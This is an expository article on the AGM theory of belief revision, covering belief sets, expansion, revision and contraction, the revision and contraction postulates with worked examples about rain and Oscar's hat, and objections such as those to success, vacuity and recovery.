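# The AGM postulates for belief revision and contraction, and their relation to coherence-based belief change

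## Beliefs as logically closed sets, and three ways to change them

Belief revision is the study, in logic and epistemology, of how a rational agent should change its beliefs, whether by taking on new information or by giving up an old opinion. Its standard theory is the AGM model, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. They proposed postulates, which are conditions that any rational way of adding or withdrawing a belief should satisfy, and proved which procedures satisfy them.

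An example from Gärdenfors's *Belief Revision* shows why anyone would want such conditions. A database contains four entries: all European swans are white; the bird caught in the trap is a swan; that bird comes from Sweden; Sweden is part of Europe. Together they imply that the bird is white, but it turns out to be black.

Adding this observation to the four entries produces a contradiction, so at least one entry must be removed, and removing any one is enough. Perhaps some European swans are black, the bird is not a swan, or it did not come from Sweden. Logic alone does not determine which of the four to remove.

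An agent who gives up the generalisation about European swans must also choose which of its weaker consequences to keep. These include "all European swans except the one caught in the trap are white" and "all European swans except some of the Swedish are white", both of which are compatible with the black bird. An agent who keeps the first gives up an opinion about one bird, while an agent who keeps only the second gives up opinions about other Swedish swans as well. Logic again permits either choice, so the agent needs a criterion from outside logic. Gärdenfors mentions two possible criteria: losing as little information as possible, and ranking beliefs by importance so that the least important go first.

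### Consequence and belief sets

To state the problem exactly, the AGM model represents beliefs as sentences of a formal language. Greek letters such as φ and ψ stand for sentences; ¬ means "not", ∧ "and", ∨ "or", → "if … then" and ↔ "if and only if". For any set of sentences A, Cn(A) is the set of everything that follows logically from A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) gives three conditions on this consequence operation:

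- Inclusion: A ⊆ Cn(A). Every premise follows from the premises.
- Monotony: if A ⊆ B, then Cn(A) ⊆ Cn(B). Extra premises never cost a conclusion.
- Iteration: Cn(Cn(A)) = Cn(A). Drawing consequences from consequences yields nothing new.

Cn must also cover at least classical propositional logic. Gärdenfors adds compactness, which means that whatever follows from an infinite set follows from some finite part of it. Monotony still allows people to lose conclusions when they change their minds, but in the AGM model this happens only because they have stopped holding some of the premises.

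A belief set is a set K of sentences that contains all its own consequences, so K = Cn(K). The agent accepts φ when φ is in K, rejects φ when ¬φ is in K, and otherwise has no opinion on φ. Most belief sets leave many questions open. An inconsistent belief set contains every sentence, because in classical logic φ implies φ ∨ ψ for any ψ, and φ ∨ ψ together with ¬φ implies ψ. The whole language is therefore the only inconsistent belief set.

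The obvious objection to closure is that nobody believes all the consequences of their beliefs. Someone who accepts the axioms of arithmetic does not believe every theorem, and has never considered most of them. Almeida and Casals (2026), in *From Doyle to AGM*, interpret closure as the assumption that agents are aware of every logical consequence of what they believe, and on that interpretation the model is false of every human being.

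In *Are Full Beliefs an Abstraction from Credal States?*, the philosopher Isaac Levi (1999) instead interprets a closed set K as what an agent is committed to believing. If φ is in K, the agent is obliged to judge φ true and to stop treating its falsehood as a serious possibility. Agents often fail to do this, and Levi lists poor memory, limited computational ability and emotional disturbance as the usual causes. The commitment remains when they fail, and it obliges them to try to do better.

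His example separates three senses in which Jones may believe that Bill is the father of Joe. First, Jones's state of belief may commit him to it. Second, he may have some of the matching dispositions, such as to say yes if asked or to include Joe in a party for all of Bill's children. Third, he may have displayed these dispositions by giving that answer or thinking the thought. A belief set records belief only in the first sense. Olsson, in *The Pragmatism of Isaac Levi*, counts this distinction between commitment and performance among the four cornerstones of Levi's epistemology.

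Levi's reading answers the complaint, since a person can be committed to infinitely many sentences without being able to think of them all. But when a mathematician proves a theorem from axioms she already accepts, her commitments do not change, so neither does K, and a theory of changes in K cannot describe this very ordinary way of learning. Hidden contradictions are a bigger problem. On this reading, a person with two incompatible opinions on some remote subject is committed to every sentence, and so has the same belief set as everyone else with inconsistent opinions. The model therefore works best for agents who start out consistent.

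### Expansion, revision and contraction

The AGM model has three operations on belief sets, which can be illustrated in a language with two basic sentences: r, "it rains", and h, "Oscar wears his hat". An interpretation assigns true or false to each basic sentence, so there are four interpretations. The agent believes that it rains and that Oscar wears his hat, so the belief set is K = Cn(r ∧ h).

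| Interpretation | r (it rains) | h (Oscar wears his hat) | Makes all of K true |
|---|---|---|---|
| r, h | true | true | yes |
| r, ¬h | true | false | no |
| ¬r, h | false | true | no |
| ¬r, ¬h | false | false | no |

Sentences that are true in the same interpretations are logically equivalent, so this language has only sixteen sentences that differ in content, one for each set of interpretations. K contains the eight that are true when it rains and Oscar wears his hat: r ∧ h, r, h, r ↔ h, r ∨ h, r → h, h → r, and the tautology. In a finite language like this one, an agent's beliefs can also be represented, without losing information, by the set of interpretations the agent has not ruled out. This set gets smaller as the beliefs get stronger.

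**Expansion**, K + φ, adds φ and its consequences and removes nothing. It has an explicit definition:

K + φ = Cn(K ∪ {φ})

An agent who believes only that it rains, and then learns that Oscar wears his hat, moves from Cn(r) to Cn(r) + h, which is K. Expanding by φ removes the interpretations in which φ is false. This works well as long as φ is consistent with K. But expanding K by ¬r removes the only remaining interpretation and produces the inconsistent belief set.

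**Revision**, K * φ, adds φ while giving up enough old beliefs to stay consistent. Suppose the agent looks out of the window and sees that it is not raining. The new belief set must contain ¬r and must be consistent, and exactly three belief sets qualify:

- Cn(¬r ∧ h): it is dry, and Oscar wears his hat anyway.
- Cn(¬r ∧ ¬h): it is dry, and Oscar has left his hat off.
- Cn(¬r): it is dry, and the agent has no opinion about the hat.

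The first result preserves the old belief h, and the second preserves another old belief, r ↔ h, that Oscar wears his hat when and only when it rains. No consistent result preserves both, because together they imply r, which contradicts the new observation. As in the swan problem, there is no logical reason to prefer either old belief.

**Contraction**, K ÷ φ, gives up φ without adding anything. Suppose the agent believed r, that it is raining, because of a weather report and now notices that the report is a week old. The report's age is no evidence of dry weather, so the agent should just stop believing r. Deleting only r is not enough, since the remaining beliefs would still imply it. The agent must also give up r ∧ h, which implies r, as well as at least one of h and r ↔ h and at least one of r ∨ h and h → r, because each pair implies r. Six belief sets lie inside K and lack r. The two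 largest are Cn(h) and Cn(r ↔ h), and their intersection is Cn(r → h). Compared with these three, the remaining sets, Cn(r ∨ h), Cn(h → r) and the set of tautologies Cn(∅), seem to give up more than necessary.

Gärdenfors points out that revision and contraction, unlike expansion, cannot be explicitly defined using only logic and set theory, because several results can fit their bare descriptions, as the counts of three and six show. The AGM model nevertheless treats both operations as functions, which yield exactly one new belief set for each belief set and input sentence. Gärdenfors concedes that this is a strong assumption, since an agent's information will often fail to single out one result. The postulates exclude some functions as irrational but leave the choice among the rest to whatever preferences the agent has.

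### Where the model came from

The theory grew out of work in philosophy, law and computing during the 1970s and early 1980s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Levi with posing many of the field's problems and supplying much of its formal framework, and William Harper with a lasting influence from the same years. Alchourrón, a legal philosopher in Buenos Aires, came to the subject through changes in legal codes. In a memoir that Hansson (2014) published in *David Makinson on Classical Methods for Non-Classical Problems*, Makinson recalls Alchourrón asking him which norms are affected when a legislature repeals something that follows only from several norms in combination. Makinson first thought that logic could not answer this. He came to think that it could at least identify regularities that every acceptable repeal should respect, and the two wrote on the problem from 1981,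 first for norms and then for arbitrary sets of sentences. Gärdenfors came to the subject through conditionals, such as "if φ were so, ψ would be so". According to Carnota and Rodríguez, in *Carlos Alchourrón y la inteligencia artificial*, he wanted a basis for their logic that did not require believing in possible worlds, and looked for it in the way people revise their beliefs. Programmers, meanwhile, needed to keep databases consistent. Jon Doyle's truth maintenance system of 1979 recorded the reasons for each stored statement, and by 1980, according to Almeida and Casals, Doyle and Philip London could list about 250 papers on revising a store of beliefs.

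Gärdenfors had treated revision as the basic operation and defined contraction from it, but Alchourrón and Makinson preferred to define revision from contraction. Carnota and Rodríguez report that contraction won by two votes to one. Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson sent their joint paper to the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* in October 1983, and it appeared in 1985.

### Coherence and foundations

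Doyle's program stored reasons, and an AGM belief set stores none. Much of the later philosophical argument about the model concerns this difference.

On the coherence approach, an agent may keep a belief, whatever its origin, as long as it fits the agent's other beliefs. A rational change keeps the beliefs consistent and alters them only as much as sufficient overall coherence requires. Gärdenfors places belief sets firmly within this approach, and stresses that an agent can accept a sentence in K without having any justification for it. In the example, an agent who gives up r may still believe h, the sentence about Oscar's hat, because none of the remaining beliefs conflicts with it.

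On the foundations approach, an agent may keep a belief only while they have a satisfactory reason for it. A rational change first discards every belief that has lost its justification, then adds those that are newly justified. Suppose an agent who hasn't seen Oscar believes he is wearing his hat (h) only because it is raining (r) and he wears his hat in the rain. If the agent gives up r, they must also give up h, but they could keep h if they had seen Oscar walk past in the hat. K is Cn(r ∧ h) in both cases, so the belief set does not distinguish an agent who saw the hat from one who inferred it. A defender of AGM can still represent the difference by assigning the two agents different contraction functions, so that removing r from K leaves Cn(h) for the agent who saw the hat and Cn(r → h) for the agent who inferred it.

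## The eight postulates for revision

Two agents with the same belief set can revise it differently, and the AGM postulates limit how far they can differ. Almeida and Casals (2026) still list eight postulates for revision as the standard set. The first six, the basic postulates, relate an input to the belief set it produces. The last two, the supplementary postulates, relate an agent's responses to different inputs.

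| Postulate | Condition |
|---|---|
| Closure | K * φ = Cn(K * φ) |
| Success | φ ∈ K * φ |
| Inclusion | K * φ ⊆ K + φ |
| Vacuity | If ¬φ ∉ K, then K + φ ⊆ K * φ |
| Consistency | If φ is consistent, then K * φ is consistent |
| Extensionality | If φ and ψ are logically equivalent, then K * φ = K * ψ |
| Superexpansion | K * (φ ∧ ψ) ⊆ (K * φ) + ψ |
| Subexpansion | If ¬ψ ∉ K * φ, then (K * φ) + ψ ⊆ K * (φ ∧ ψ) |

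### Informational economy

Gärdenfors motivates the postulates by what he calls the criterion of informational economy. Information usually takes effort to acquire, so an agent who has to change their beliefs should not lose any of it unnecessarily. A revision should be the smallest change that accommodates the input consistently.

He admits that the loss is hard to measure. Counting the sentences the agent gives up, the obvious proposal, works poorly in the rain-and-hat example. When the agent sees that it is not raining, Cn(¬r ∧ h) preserves four of the eight distinct sentences in K = Cn(r ∧ h), and Cn(¬r ∧ ¬h) preserves a different four, so counting cannot separate them. Cn(¬r) preserves only two, so counting ranks it below both, although suspending judgement about Oscar's hat seems perfectly sensible for an agent with no reason to prefer either old belief.

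Gärdenfors relies on a ranking of beliefs by importance rather than trying to repair the measure. The postulates describe features that a revision should have whatever the ranking is.

### The six basic postulates

Closure requires the result of a revision to be a belief set again. Without it, an agent who sees a dry street could end up holding ¬r and h but not ¬r ∧ h. This makes no sense if belief sets record commitments, as Levi proposes, because anyone committed to both sentences is committed to their conjunction.

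Success requires the agent to accept the input. Without it, an agent could keep K whenever the input contradicts K. For example, they could see that the street is dry and still believe that it is raining. In the rain-and-hat case, this agent satisfies the other seven postulates, so only success requires an agent to accept input that conflicts with their current beliefs.

Revision is normally needed when an input contradicts K, but a revision function must also return a result when there is no conflict. In that case, Gärdenfors identifies revision with expansion, so that K * φ = K + φ. For technical reasons, he splits this equation into two postulates, inclusion and vacuity.

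Inclusion stops the agent from adding too much. Without it, an agent who believes only that it is raining, and hears again that it is raining, could start to believe that Oscar wears his hat, which follows from nothing they believed or heard. When φ contradicts K, the expansion K + φ is the whole language, so inclusion has no effect.

Vacuity stops the agent from removing too much. If φ is compatible with K, the agent has no need to give anything up, so by informational economy they should keep everything. Without vacuity, an agent could set K * φ = Cn(φ) for every input, since this satisfies the other seven postulates. If such an agent believed that it was raining and then heard that Oscar wears his hat, they would stop believing that it was raining.

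Consistency requires the revised belief set to be consistent, which is the purpose of revision, unless the input is itself contradictory. Without this postulate, the agent could treat every revision as an expansion, and would then believe every sentence in the language on seeing the dry street. Gärdenfors applies the postulate to every belief set, including the inconsistent one, so an agent who starts with contradictory beliefs becomes consistent by accepting any consistent input.

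Extensionality makes the result depend on the input's content, not its wording. Without it, an agent could conclude that Oscar has kept his hat on after revising by ¬r, but that he has taken it off after revising by ¬¬¬r.

### The two supplementary postulates

Suppose the agent, who believes r ∧ h, learns that the two sentences r and h are not both true. Call this input φ, or ¬(r ∧ h). It leaves three interpretations open: rain without the hat, the hat without rain, and neither. Let ψ be a second piece of information, r ∨ h, that at least one of the two sentences is true.

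An agent can accept φ and ψ together by revising K by φ ∧ ψ, or revise by φ first and then add ψ to the result. If ψ is consistent with K * φ, adding it requires no further removals, so expansion is enough. Gärdenfors's thought is that the two methods should then give the same result. The smallest change that brings in both sentences should be the smallest change that brings in φ, followed by the addition of ψ. In symbols, K * (φ ∧ ψ) = (K * φ) + ψ whenever ¬ψ is not in K * φ. Superexpansion and subexpansion are the two inclusions that make up this equation.

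Superexpansion prevents an agent who revises directly by φ ∧ ψ from gaining beliefs that it would not reach by revising by φ and then adding ψ. An agent would violate it by leaving all three interpretations open in response to φ, but concluding in response to φ ∧ ψ that it is raining and Oscar has no hat. Adding ψ excludes only the case in which neither is true. It gives no reason to choose between the other two, and the agent had no preference between them before, so nothing supports the new belief about the weather.

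Subexpansion prevents an agent who revises directly by φ ∧ ψ from losing beliefs they would hold if they revised by φ and then added ψ. Suppose an agent responds to φ alone by concluding that it is raining and Oscar has no hat, which already implies ψ. If the same agent instead hears φ ∧ ψ, they conclude only that exactly one of r and h is true. They lose the more specific conclusion because they were also told ψ, which they would have inferred from φ anyway.

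Subexpansion includes a condition because ψ may conflict with K * φ, the agent's beliefs after revising by φ. If it does, (K * φ) + ψ contains every sentence of the language. Superexpansion is then trivially true, but subexpansion without its condition would require the agent to believe everything after revising by φ ∧ ψ.

A committee that prefers Ann to Ben and Cleo should still choose Ann if Cleo withdraws. The two postulates place the same requirement on the choice among interpretations. *When is an example a counterexample?* (Pacuit, Pedersen and Romeijn, 2013) lists their combination as "Arrow", after the economist Kenneth Arrow, who studied such conditions on choice.

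There is an equivalent condition on disjunctions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to the philosopher Hans Rott and calls disjunctive factoring:

K * (φ ∨ ψ) equals K * φ, K * ψ, or (K * φ) ∩ (K * ψ).

Factoring requires that an agent who learns that φ or ψ is true end up with the beliefs they would have after learning φ, the beliefs they would have after learning ψ, or exactly the beliefs common to both. Given the six basic postulates, factoring holds if and only if both supplementary postulates hold.

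One direction has a short proof. Let D be K * (φ ∨ ψ), and suppose φ ∨ ψ is consistent, since otherwise all the revised sets are the whole language. Because (φ ∨ ψ) ∧ φ is equivalent to φ, the supplementary postulates give K * φ = D + φ if D is consistent with φ. Likewise, K * ψ = D + ψ if D is consistent with ψ.

- If D is consistent with both, then K * φ ∩ K * ψ contains exactly what follows from D together with φ ∨ ψ. By success D already contains φ ∨ ψ, so this intersection is D.
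- If D is inconsistent with φ, then D contains ¬φ, and therefore ψ. Adding ψ changes nothing, so K * ψ = D. The case where D is inconsistent with ψ is the same with the letters exchanged.

For example, the condition applies to an agent who, on learning ¬r, would conclude that it is dry and Oscar wears his hat, and, on learning ¬h, would conclude that it is raining and he does not. If this agent learns ¬(r ∧ h), which is equivalent to ¬r ∨ ¬h, they may adopt either conclusion or believe only that exactly one of r and h is true. They must rule out that both are false, because they would have ruled it out on learning either ¬r or ¬h.

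### From 189 revision functions to 13

The rain-and-hat case is small enough to count every revision function that the postulates allow for K. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reduces the six basic postulates to a rule about which interpretations the new belief set leaves open. The agent must select only interpretations in which φ is true, and at least one if any exist. If K leaves open any interpretations in which φ is true, the agent must select all of those and no others.

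Of the sixteen inputs that differ in content, eight are true in the one interpretation that K leaves open, and they leave K unchanged. The contradiction produces the whole language. Seven inputs remain, each false in the interpretation the agent started with:

- r ∧ ¬h, ¬r ∧ h and ¬r ∧ ¬h are each true in one interpretation, so each allows one result.
- ¬r, ¬h and "exactly one of r and h" are each true in two interpretations. The agent can select either or both, so each allows three results.
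- ¬(r ∧ h) is true in all three remaining interpretations. Three items have seven non-empty selections, so it allows seven results.

The basic postulates let the agent make these choices independently, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 × 7 = 189 revision functions.

Under the supplementary postulates, the agent's response to ¬(r ∧ h) determines most of their other responses. If they select one interpretation, which they can do in three ways, they must select it again for both of the two-interpretation inputs that are true there. The third such input still allows three results, so this case gives nine functions. If they select two interpretations, again in three ways, or all three, everything else is determined. These cases give three functions and one function, for a total of 13.

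Superexpansion alone would reduce the 189 functions to 49, and subexpansion alone would reduce them to 45. Together they leave 13, which is also the number of ways to rank three items when ties are allowed. A theorem connecting revision functions with rankings of interpretations explains the match.

Gärdenfors thinks a remainder of this kind is appropriate. The 13 functions differ in which of three situations is most believable if the agent turns out to be wrong about rain and hat, and an agent needs opinions about Oscar to decide that. One of the 13 keeps only the input whenever the input contradicts K. Critics take this to show that the postulates do not enforce minimal change.

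The count also concerns a single belief set. Freund and Lehmann (1994) point out in *Belief revision and rational inference* that whenever a postulate mentions more than one revision, all the revisions start from the same belief set. The postulates therefore constrain the revision of each belief set separately, and how an agent revises Cn(r ∧ h) places no limit on how they would revise Cn(r).

### Must the agent accept every input?

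Success is the most controversial of the six basic postulates, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. It requires an agent to accept even a contradictory input, and therefore to believe every sentence in the language. Some consistent inputs can also be a problem, because an agent may find a statement so implausible that nothing could persuade them of it. *A semantic approach to non-prioritized belief revision* (2021) adds that a model of how people actually revise their beliefs should not always have them believe what they are told.

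Non-prioritized revision is the general name for models in which the agent may refuse an input. *Non-prioritized Belief Change* (Fermé, Garapa and Reis, 2026) classifies the models published since 1985, some of which also let the agent refuse to give up a belief.

The designs differ in how an agent standing in the rain would respond to news by telephone. In screened revision, which Makinson proposed in 1997, the agent has a set of core beliefs that no revision can remove. If r is a core belief, the agent rejects ¬r. They accept ¬h but must keep r, which leaves them with Cn(r ∧ ¬h). In credibility-limited revision, the agent has a set of sentences they find credible. They revise as usual by any input from this set, and any other input leaves K unchanged. In selective revision, the agent can accept part of the input. If told that it is dry and that Oscar has no hat, they might ignore the claim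 about the weather and revise only by ¬h.

Freund and Lehmann defend the success postulate. They agree that the input should not always take priority, but they take AGM to assume that the agent has a good reason to trust φ more than K. On this reading, the agent has already decided to believe the input before the theory applies. Credibility-limited and selective revision fit this reading well, because in both the agent first decides what to accept and then performs an ordinary AGM revision. A contradictory input causes no trouble either, since a sensible agent rejects it at the first step.

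The defence is weaker when the decision to accept an input depends on which beliefs the agent would have to give up. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes an operation called semi-revision, in which the agent accepts a conflicting input only if it has more epistemic value than the old beliefs that contradict it. The agent must therefore compare the input with the beliefs they would lose by accepting it. But a theory of revision was meant to help the agent choose which beliefs to lose, so it is hard to finish deciding whether to accept the input before starting to revise.

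### Counterexamples to vacuity and subexpansion

Other critics accept success but reject what the postulates require when new information is consistent with an agent's beliefs. Lin, in *Belief Revision Theory*, presents a case about three composers, adapted from one Robert Stalnaker published in 1994. An agent believes that Verdi is Italian, that Bizet is French and that Satie is French. On learning that Verdi and Bizet are compatriots, the agent gives up both beliefs about those two, who might both be French or both be Italian, but still believes that Satie is French.

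Next the agent learns that Verdi and Satie are compatriots. This is compatible with their current beliefs, because all three composers might be French. Vacuity therefore requires the agent to keep the belief that Satie is French and to conclude that Verdi and Bizet are French as well. Lin's agent instead reasons that the two reports together imply that all three composers are compatriots, who could be French or Italian, and so gives up the belief that Satie is French. This violates vacuity, but nothing in the story suggests that the agent is irrational.

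Stalnaker himself was criticizing subexpansion. His version compares what an agent would believe after the first report with what they would believe after both reports together. Subexpansion again requires the agent to conclude that all three are French.

A defender of AGM can argue that it is odd for the agent to regard "all Italian" as possible again after the second report. After the first report, the agent regarded "all French" as possible and "all Italian" as false, and the second report gives no evidence for one over the other.

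The best answer is that the second report removes the agent's reason for dismissing "all Italian". That possibility changes the original beliefs about both Bizet and Satie, which was unnecessary when the agent could accommodate the first report by changing Bizet's nationality alone. The second report rules out that option, so the agent must change either Verdi's nationality or both Bizet's and Satie's. An agent who counts changes will prefer to change Verdi's and will satisfy the postulates, while one who sees no basis for comparing Verdi with the other two will do neither. The disagreement is therefore about whether a rational agent must be able to make such comparisons, and it is difficult to see why they must.

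A set of postulates that Lin calls P+ is weaker than the full eight. It retains closure, success, consistency and extensionality, and adds a condition named Or, under which whatever belongs to both K * φ and K * ψ also belongs to K * (φ ∨ ψ). Given the other postulates, Or is equivalent to superexpansion, so P+ keeps one of the two supplementary postulates. It restricts the other, subexpansion, to the case in which the agent already believes ψ after revising by φ, and it drops vacuity. Freund and Lehmann report that some authors also reject subexpansion, but suspect that their main motive is to make room for other postulates that conflict with it.

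The computer scientists Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon make a different case against vacuity. In their example, an agent believes that a table holds either a book or a magazine, but not both. If the agent hears that there is a book on the table, they should conclude that there is no magazine. But if they hear that somebody has just put a book on the table, they should not draw that conclusion, because the magazine may already have been there. The new information is compatible with the old beliefs in both cases, so vacuity seems to require the agent to conclude each time that there is no magazine.

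Lin defends AGM by replying that the second story leaves out the time. The agent believed that exactly one of the items was on the table before somebody brought the book, but had no such belief about the table afterwards. Once the sentences mention times, the agent can keep every old belief, add the new one, and still have no opinion about the magazine. This seems right as a defence of the postulate. It is less useful to a programmer whose database cannot represent time, and Lin reads Katsuno and Mendelzon's paper as addressed to such people. Freund and Lehmann explicitly restrict AGM revision to cases where an agent's information changes while the world stays the same.

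Lin also describes an agent who believed A, learned B, and for no good reason switched from A to ¬A. She remembers the mistake, and now learns an unrelated fact C. Vacuity requires her to keep ¬A, but it would be more sensible to return to A. Similar cases arise for any postulate that depends only on the logical form of beliefs, because it cannot take account of what she believes about her own history. Lin concludes that such postulates cannot be requirements on what an ordinary person should do at a given moment. Most of the literature applies them to an ideal agent who has never violated them, which avoids the difficulty but does not explain how they bear on everyone else.

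### Information that the story leaves out

Pointing out the missing times in the book-and-magazine case is one instance of a general defence of the postulates. A story may seem to refute a postulate because its description of the input omits what the agent learns from how the input arrived.

Suppose a passenger hears that their train will leave from platform 1 or 2, and expects platform 1, the usual one. If they had heard "platform 1, 2 or 9" instead, they would have expected platform 2, because the railway uses platform 9 only during repairs, when most trains leave from platform 2. This looks like a violation of the supplementary postulates. Under those postulates, adding "not platform 9" to the longer announcement should not change the passenger's belief that the train will leave from platform 2. But "platform 1, 2 or 9, and not 9" is equivalent to "platform 1 or 2", which led them to expect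 platform 1.

The passenger did nothing wrong. They learned from the longer announcement that platform 9 was in use, and inferred that repairs were under way. If the input includes this fact, adding "not platform 9" no longer makes it equivalent to the shorter announcement, so the conflict disappears.

Rott and Stalnaker disagree about what to conclude from such additional information, or meta-information, in the case of Rott's well-known proposed counterexample to several AGM postulates. As Pacuit and colleagues quote the exchange, Stalnaker takes Rott to hold that the meta-information explains why the example conflicts with the postulates. Stalnaker holds that it shows there is no conflict, because the conditions for applying the postulates are not met.

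Pacuit and colleagues side largely with Stalnaker on this point. They imagine two closed boxes with a coin in each. Ann, an expert on the first box, reports tails, and so does Bob, an expert on the second. Then Charles, who is more reliable than either, reports that the first coin shows heads. The agent should still believe Bob about the second coin if the coins and the reports are independent, but perhaps not if Ann and Bob used the same faulty method. The story does not specify which is the case, so an intuition about it cannot refute a theory.

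They develop the argument in detail for a similar case that Stalnaker used against a postulate for repeated revision. They build some probability models in which the reports are independent, and others in which one false report makes another more likely. The agent keeps the belief about the second coin in the first kind of model and gives it up in the second. Both kinds can satisfy all eight AGM postulates.

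If a defender may always add information to the story, no example could count against the postulates. To avoid this, Pacuit and colleagues propose a test based on a condition from probability theory called coarsening at random. Roughly, the condition holds when an agent can reason from the content of a message alone and ignore how the message came about. It fails for the passenger because the choice of platforms in the announcement is informative. When the condition fails, the modeller should first add the missing information. If every way of adding it is impossible or contrived, the example is a genuine counterexample.

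By this test, the example of the three composers is harder to explain away than that of the train. Lin considers the reply that nobody receives the bare information that Verdi and Satie are compatriots, only something like "my music teacher says that Verdi and Satie are compatriots". But vacuity applies to this input too, so if the teacher's remark is compatible with the agent's beliefs, the agent must still keep believing that Satie is French. The defence works only if the agent was previously certain that the teacher would not say such a thing, which would be an odd certainty for someone who thinks all three composers may well be French.

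The defence also has a problem, which Lin describes as a slippery slope. If "Verdi and Satie are compatriots" is too rich to be an input, then "the teacher says that they are compatriots" is arguably too rich as well. Strictly, the agent receives only the fact that the teacher uttered certain words. This makes Success easy to accept, since an agent can believe that the teacher uttered the words without believing what the teacher said. But people seldom hold prior beliefs that contradict facts of this kind, and the theory of revision was designed to handle conflicts between inputs and beliefs.

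## The postulates for contraction and the dispute over recovery

Contraction, written K ÷ φ, is the operation by which the agent with the week-old weather report stops believing that it is raining. It has eight postulates of its own, and Gärdenfors relies on informational economy even more to motivate these than to motivate the postulates for revision.

| Postulate | Condition |
|---|---|
| Closure | K ÷ φ = Cn(K ÷ φ) |
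| Inclusion | K ÷ φ ⊆ K |
| Vacuity | If φ ∉ K, then K ÷ φ = K |
| Success | If φ is not a tautology, then φ ∉ K ÷ φ |
| Extensionality | If φ and ψ are logically equivalent, then K ÷ φ = K ÷ ψ |
| Recovery | K ⊆ (K ÷ φ) + φ |
| Conjunctive overlap | (K ÷ φ) ∩ (K ÷ ψ) ⊆ K ÷ (φ ∧ ψ) |
| Conjunctive inclusion | If φ ∉ K ÷ (φ ∧ ψ), then K ÷ (φ ∧ ψ) ⊆ K ÷ φ |

### What the agent may give up

Closure and extensionality have the same motives as their counterparts for revision. Inclusion stops the agent from acquiring beliefs during contraction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection that people usually stop believing φ because they have learned something that counts against it, and arguably this new information belongs in the result. The agent with the old weather report, for instance, now believes that the report is old. Anyone who wants to keep inclusion has to treat that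 discovery as a separate expansion.

Vacuity requires an agent who does not believe φ to keep all of its beliefs, since there is nothing to remove. Success requires an agent contracting by φ to stop believing φ, unless φ is a tautology, because every belief set contains all tautologies. Some critics want further exceptions, since an agent may refuse to withdraw other beliefs too.

When φ is in K, none of these five postulates requires the agent to keep any belief except the tautologies. An agent who noticed the date of the weather report could give up everything else they believed. An agent who did this whenever they had to give up a belief would satisfy every postulate in the table except recovery.

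Recovery rules this out by requiring that an agent who gives up φ and then adds it back regain every belief they started with. In the rain-and-hat example, six belief sets lie inside K = Cn(r ∧ h) and lack r. Recovery allows three of them, Cn(h), Cn(r ↔ h) and Cn(r → h), because adding r to any of these yields K again. Adding r to Cn(r ∨ h), Cn(h → r) or Cn(∅) yields only Cn(r), so the agent does not regain the belief about Oscar's hat.

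Recovery is equivalent to requiring an agent who gives up φ to keep the conditional φ → ψ for every ψ in K. This is because ψ follows from K ÷ φ together with φ exactly when φ → ψ follows from K ÷ φ alone. In the example, the three results that recovery allows are exactly those that contain r → h.

### Giving up a conjunction

To stop believing r ∧ h, an agent has to stop believing r, or h, or both. Suppose they give up r and keep h. Conjunctive inclusion then requires them to keep h when they contract by r alone. They can give up r without giving up h, so losing h as well would be unnecessary.

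Conjunctive overlap requires that any belief kept when giving up each of two sentences separately is also kept when giving up their conjunction. Suppose the agent would move to Cn(h) on giving up r, and to Cn(r) on giving up h. Both results contain r ∨ h. The agent must then still believe r ∨ h after giving up r ∧ h, because that belief survives giving up either conjunct.

Given the basic postulates, the two conditions together are equivalent to a factoring condition like the one for revision: K ÷ (φ ∧ ψ) equals K ÷ φ, K ÷ ψ, or (K ÷ φ) ∩ (K ÷ ψ). When contracting by r ∧ h, the agent just described can end up with Cn(h), Cn(r) or Cn(r ∨ h). Caridroit, Konieczny and Marquis (2017) point out in *Contraction in propositional logic* that the result depends on which conjunct matters more to the agent. If the agent still believes ψ after giving up φ ∧ ψ, then ψ mattered more than φ, and the operation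 amounts to contracting by φ.

### From contraction to revision and back

Two equations connect contraction with revision. The Levi identity defines revision from contraction:

K * φ = (K ÷ ¬φ) + φ

The agent first gives up ¬φ, which makes room for φ, and then adds φ. The Harper identity, named after William Harper, goes the other way:

K ÷ φ = K ∩ (K * ¬φ)

To give up φ, the agent considers what they would believe if they learned ¬φ, and keeps the old beliefs that would survive. Schulte explains in *How do the Harper and Levi Identities Constrain Belief Change?* that if K * ¬φ is a minimal change, it keeps as much of K as accepting ¬φ permits, so the beliefs common to both are a good candidate for the smallest contraction that leaves ¬φ possible.

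In the example, the identities pair the three ways of revising K by ¬r with the three ways of contracting K by r that recovery allows:

| K * ¬r | K ÷ r |
|---|---|
| Cn(¬r ∧ h) | Cn(h) |
| Cn(¬r ∧ ¬h) | Cn(r ↔ h) |
| Cn(¬r) | Cn(r → h) |

Gärdenfors presents two theorems which show that this works in general. According to the first, if a contraction function satisfies closure, inclusion, vacuity, success and extensionality, then the Levi identity yields a revision function that satisfies all six basic revision postulates. The proof takes them one at a time:

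- Closure and success hold because expanding by φ always produces a belief set that contains φ.
- Inclusion holds because K ÷ ¬φ lies inside K, so adding φ to it cannot produce more than K + φ.
- Vacuity holds because the agent has nothing to remove if ¬φ is not in K, and the result is then K + φ.
- Consistency holds because ¬φ is not a tautology if φ is consistent. The agent therefore succeeds in giving up ¬φ, and can add φ without contradiction.
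- Extensionality carries over directly.

Recovery appears nowhere in this argument. A critic can reject it and still get every basic postulate for revision.

The rest of the theorem, which Gärdenfors and Caridroit and colleagues state on the same terms, is that conjunctive inclusion yields subexpansion and conjunctive overlap yields superexpansion. Without recovery, the first claim is correct but the second is not. Suppose an agent with the belief set K moves to Cn(r) to give up r → h, to Cn(h) to give up h → r or r ↔ h, and to Cn(h → r) to give up r ∨ h or h. To give up r or r ∧ h, the agent gives up everything except the tautologies. This agent satisfies every contraction postulate except recovery. By the Levi identity, if they learn ¬(r ∧ h), they leave all three remaining interpretations open, but if they learn that exactly one of r and h is true, they conclude that it is dry and Oscar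 is wearing his hat. Superexpansion forbids this unsupported conclusion, so a contraction without recovery needs some other condition to guarantee superexpansion.

The second theorem goes from revision to contraction. If a revision function satisfies the six basic postulates, the Harper identity yields a contraction function that satisfies the six basic contraction postulates, and the two supplementary postulates also carry over. This time recovery follows automatically. If ψ is in K, then so is φ → ψ, because K is closed. The revised set K * ¬φ contains ¬φ, so it also contains φ → ψ. The conditional is therefore in the intersection of the two sets, which is the contracted set, and an agent who adds φ back regains ψ.

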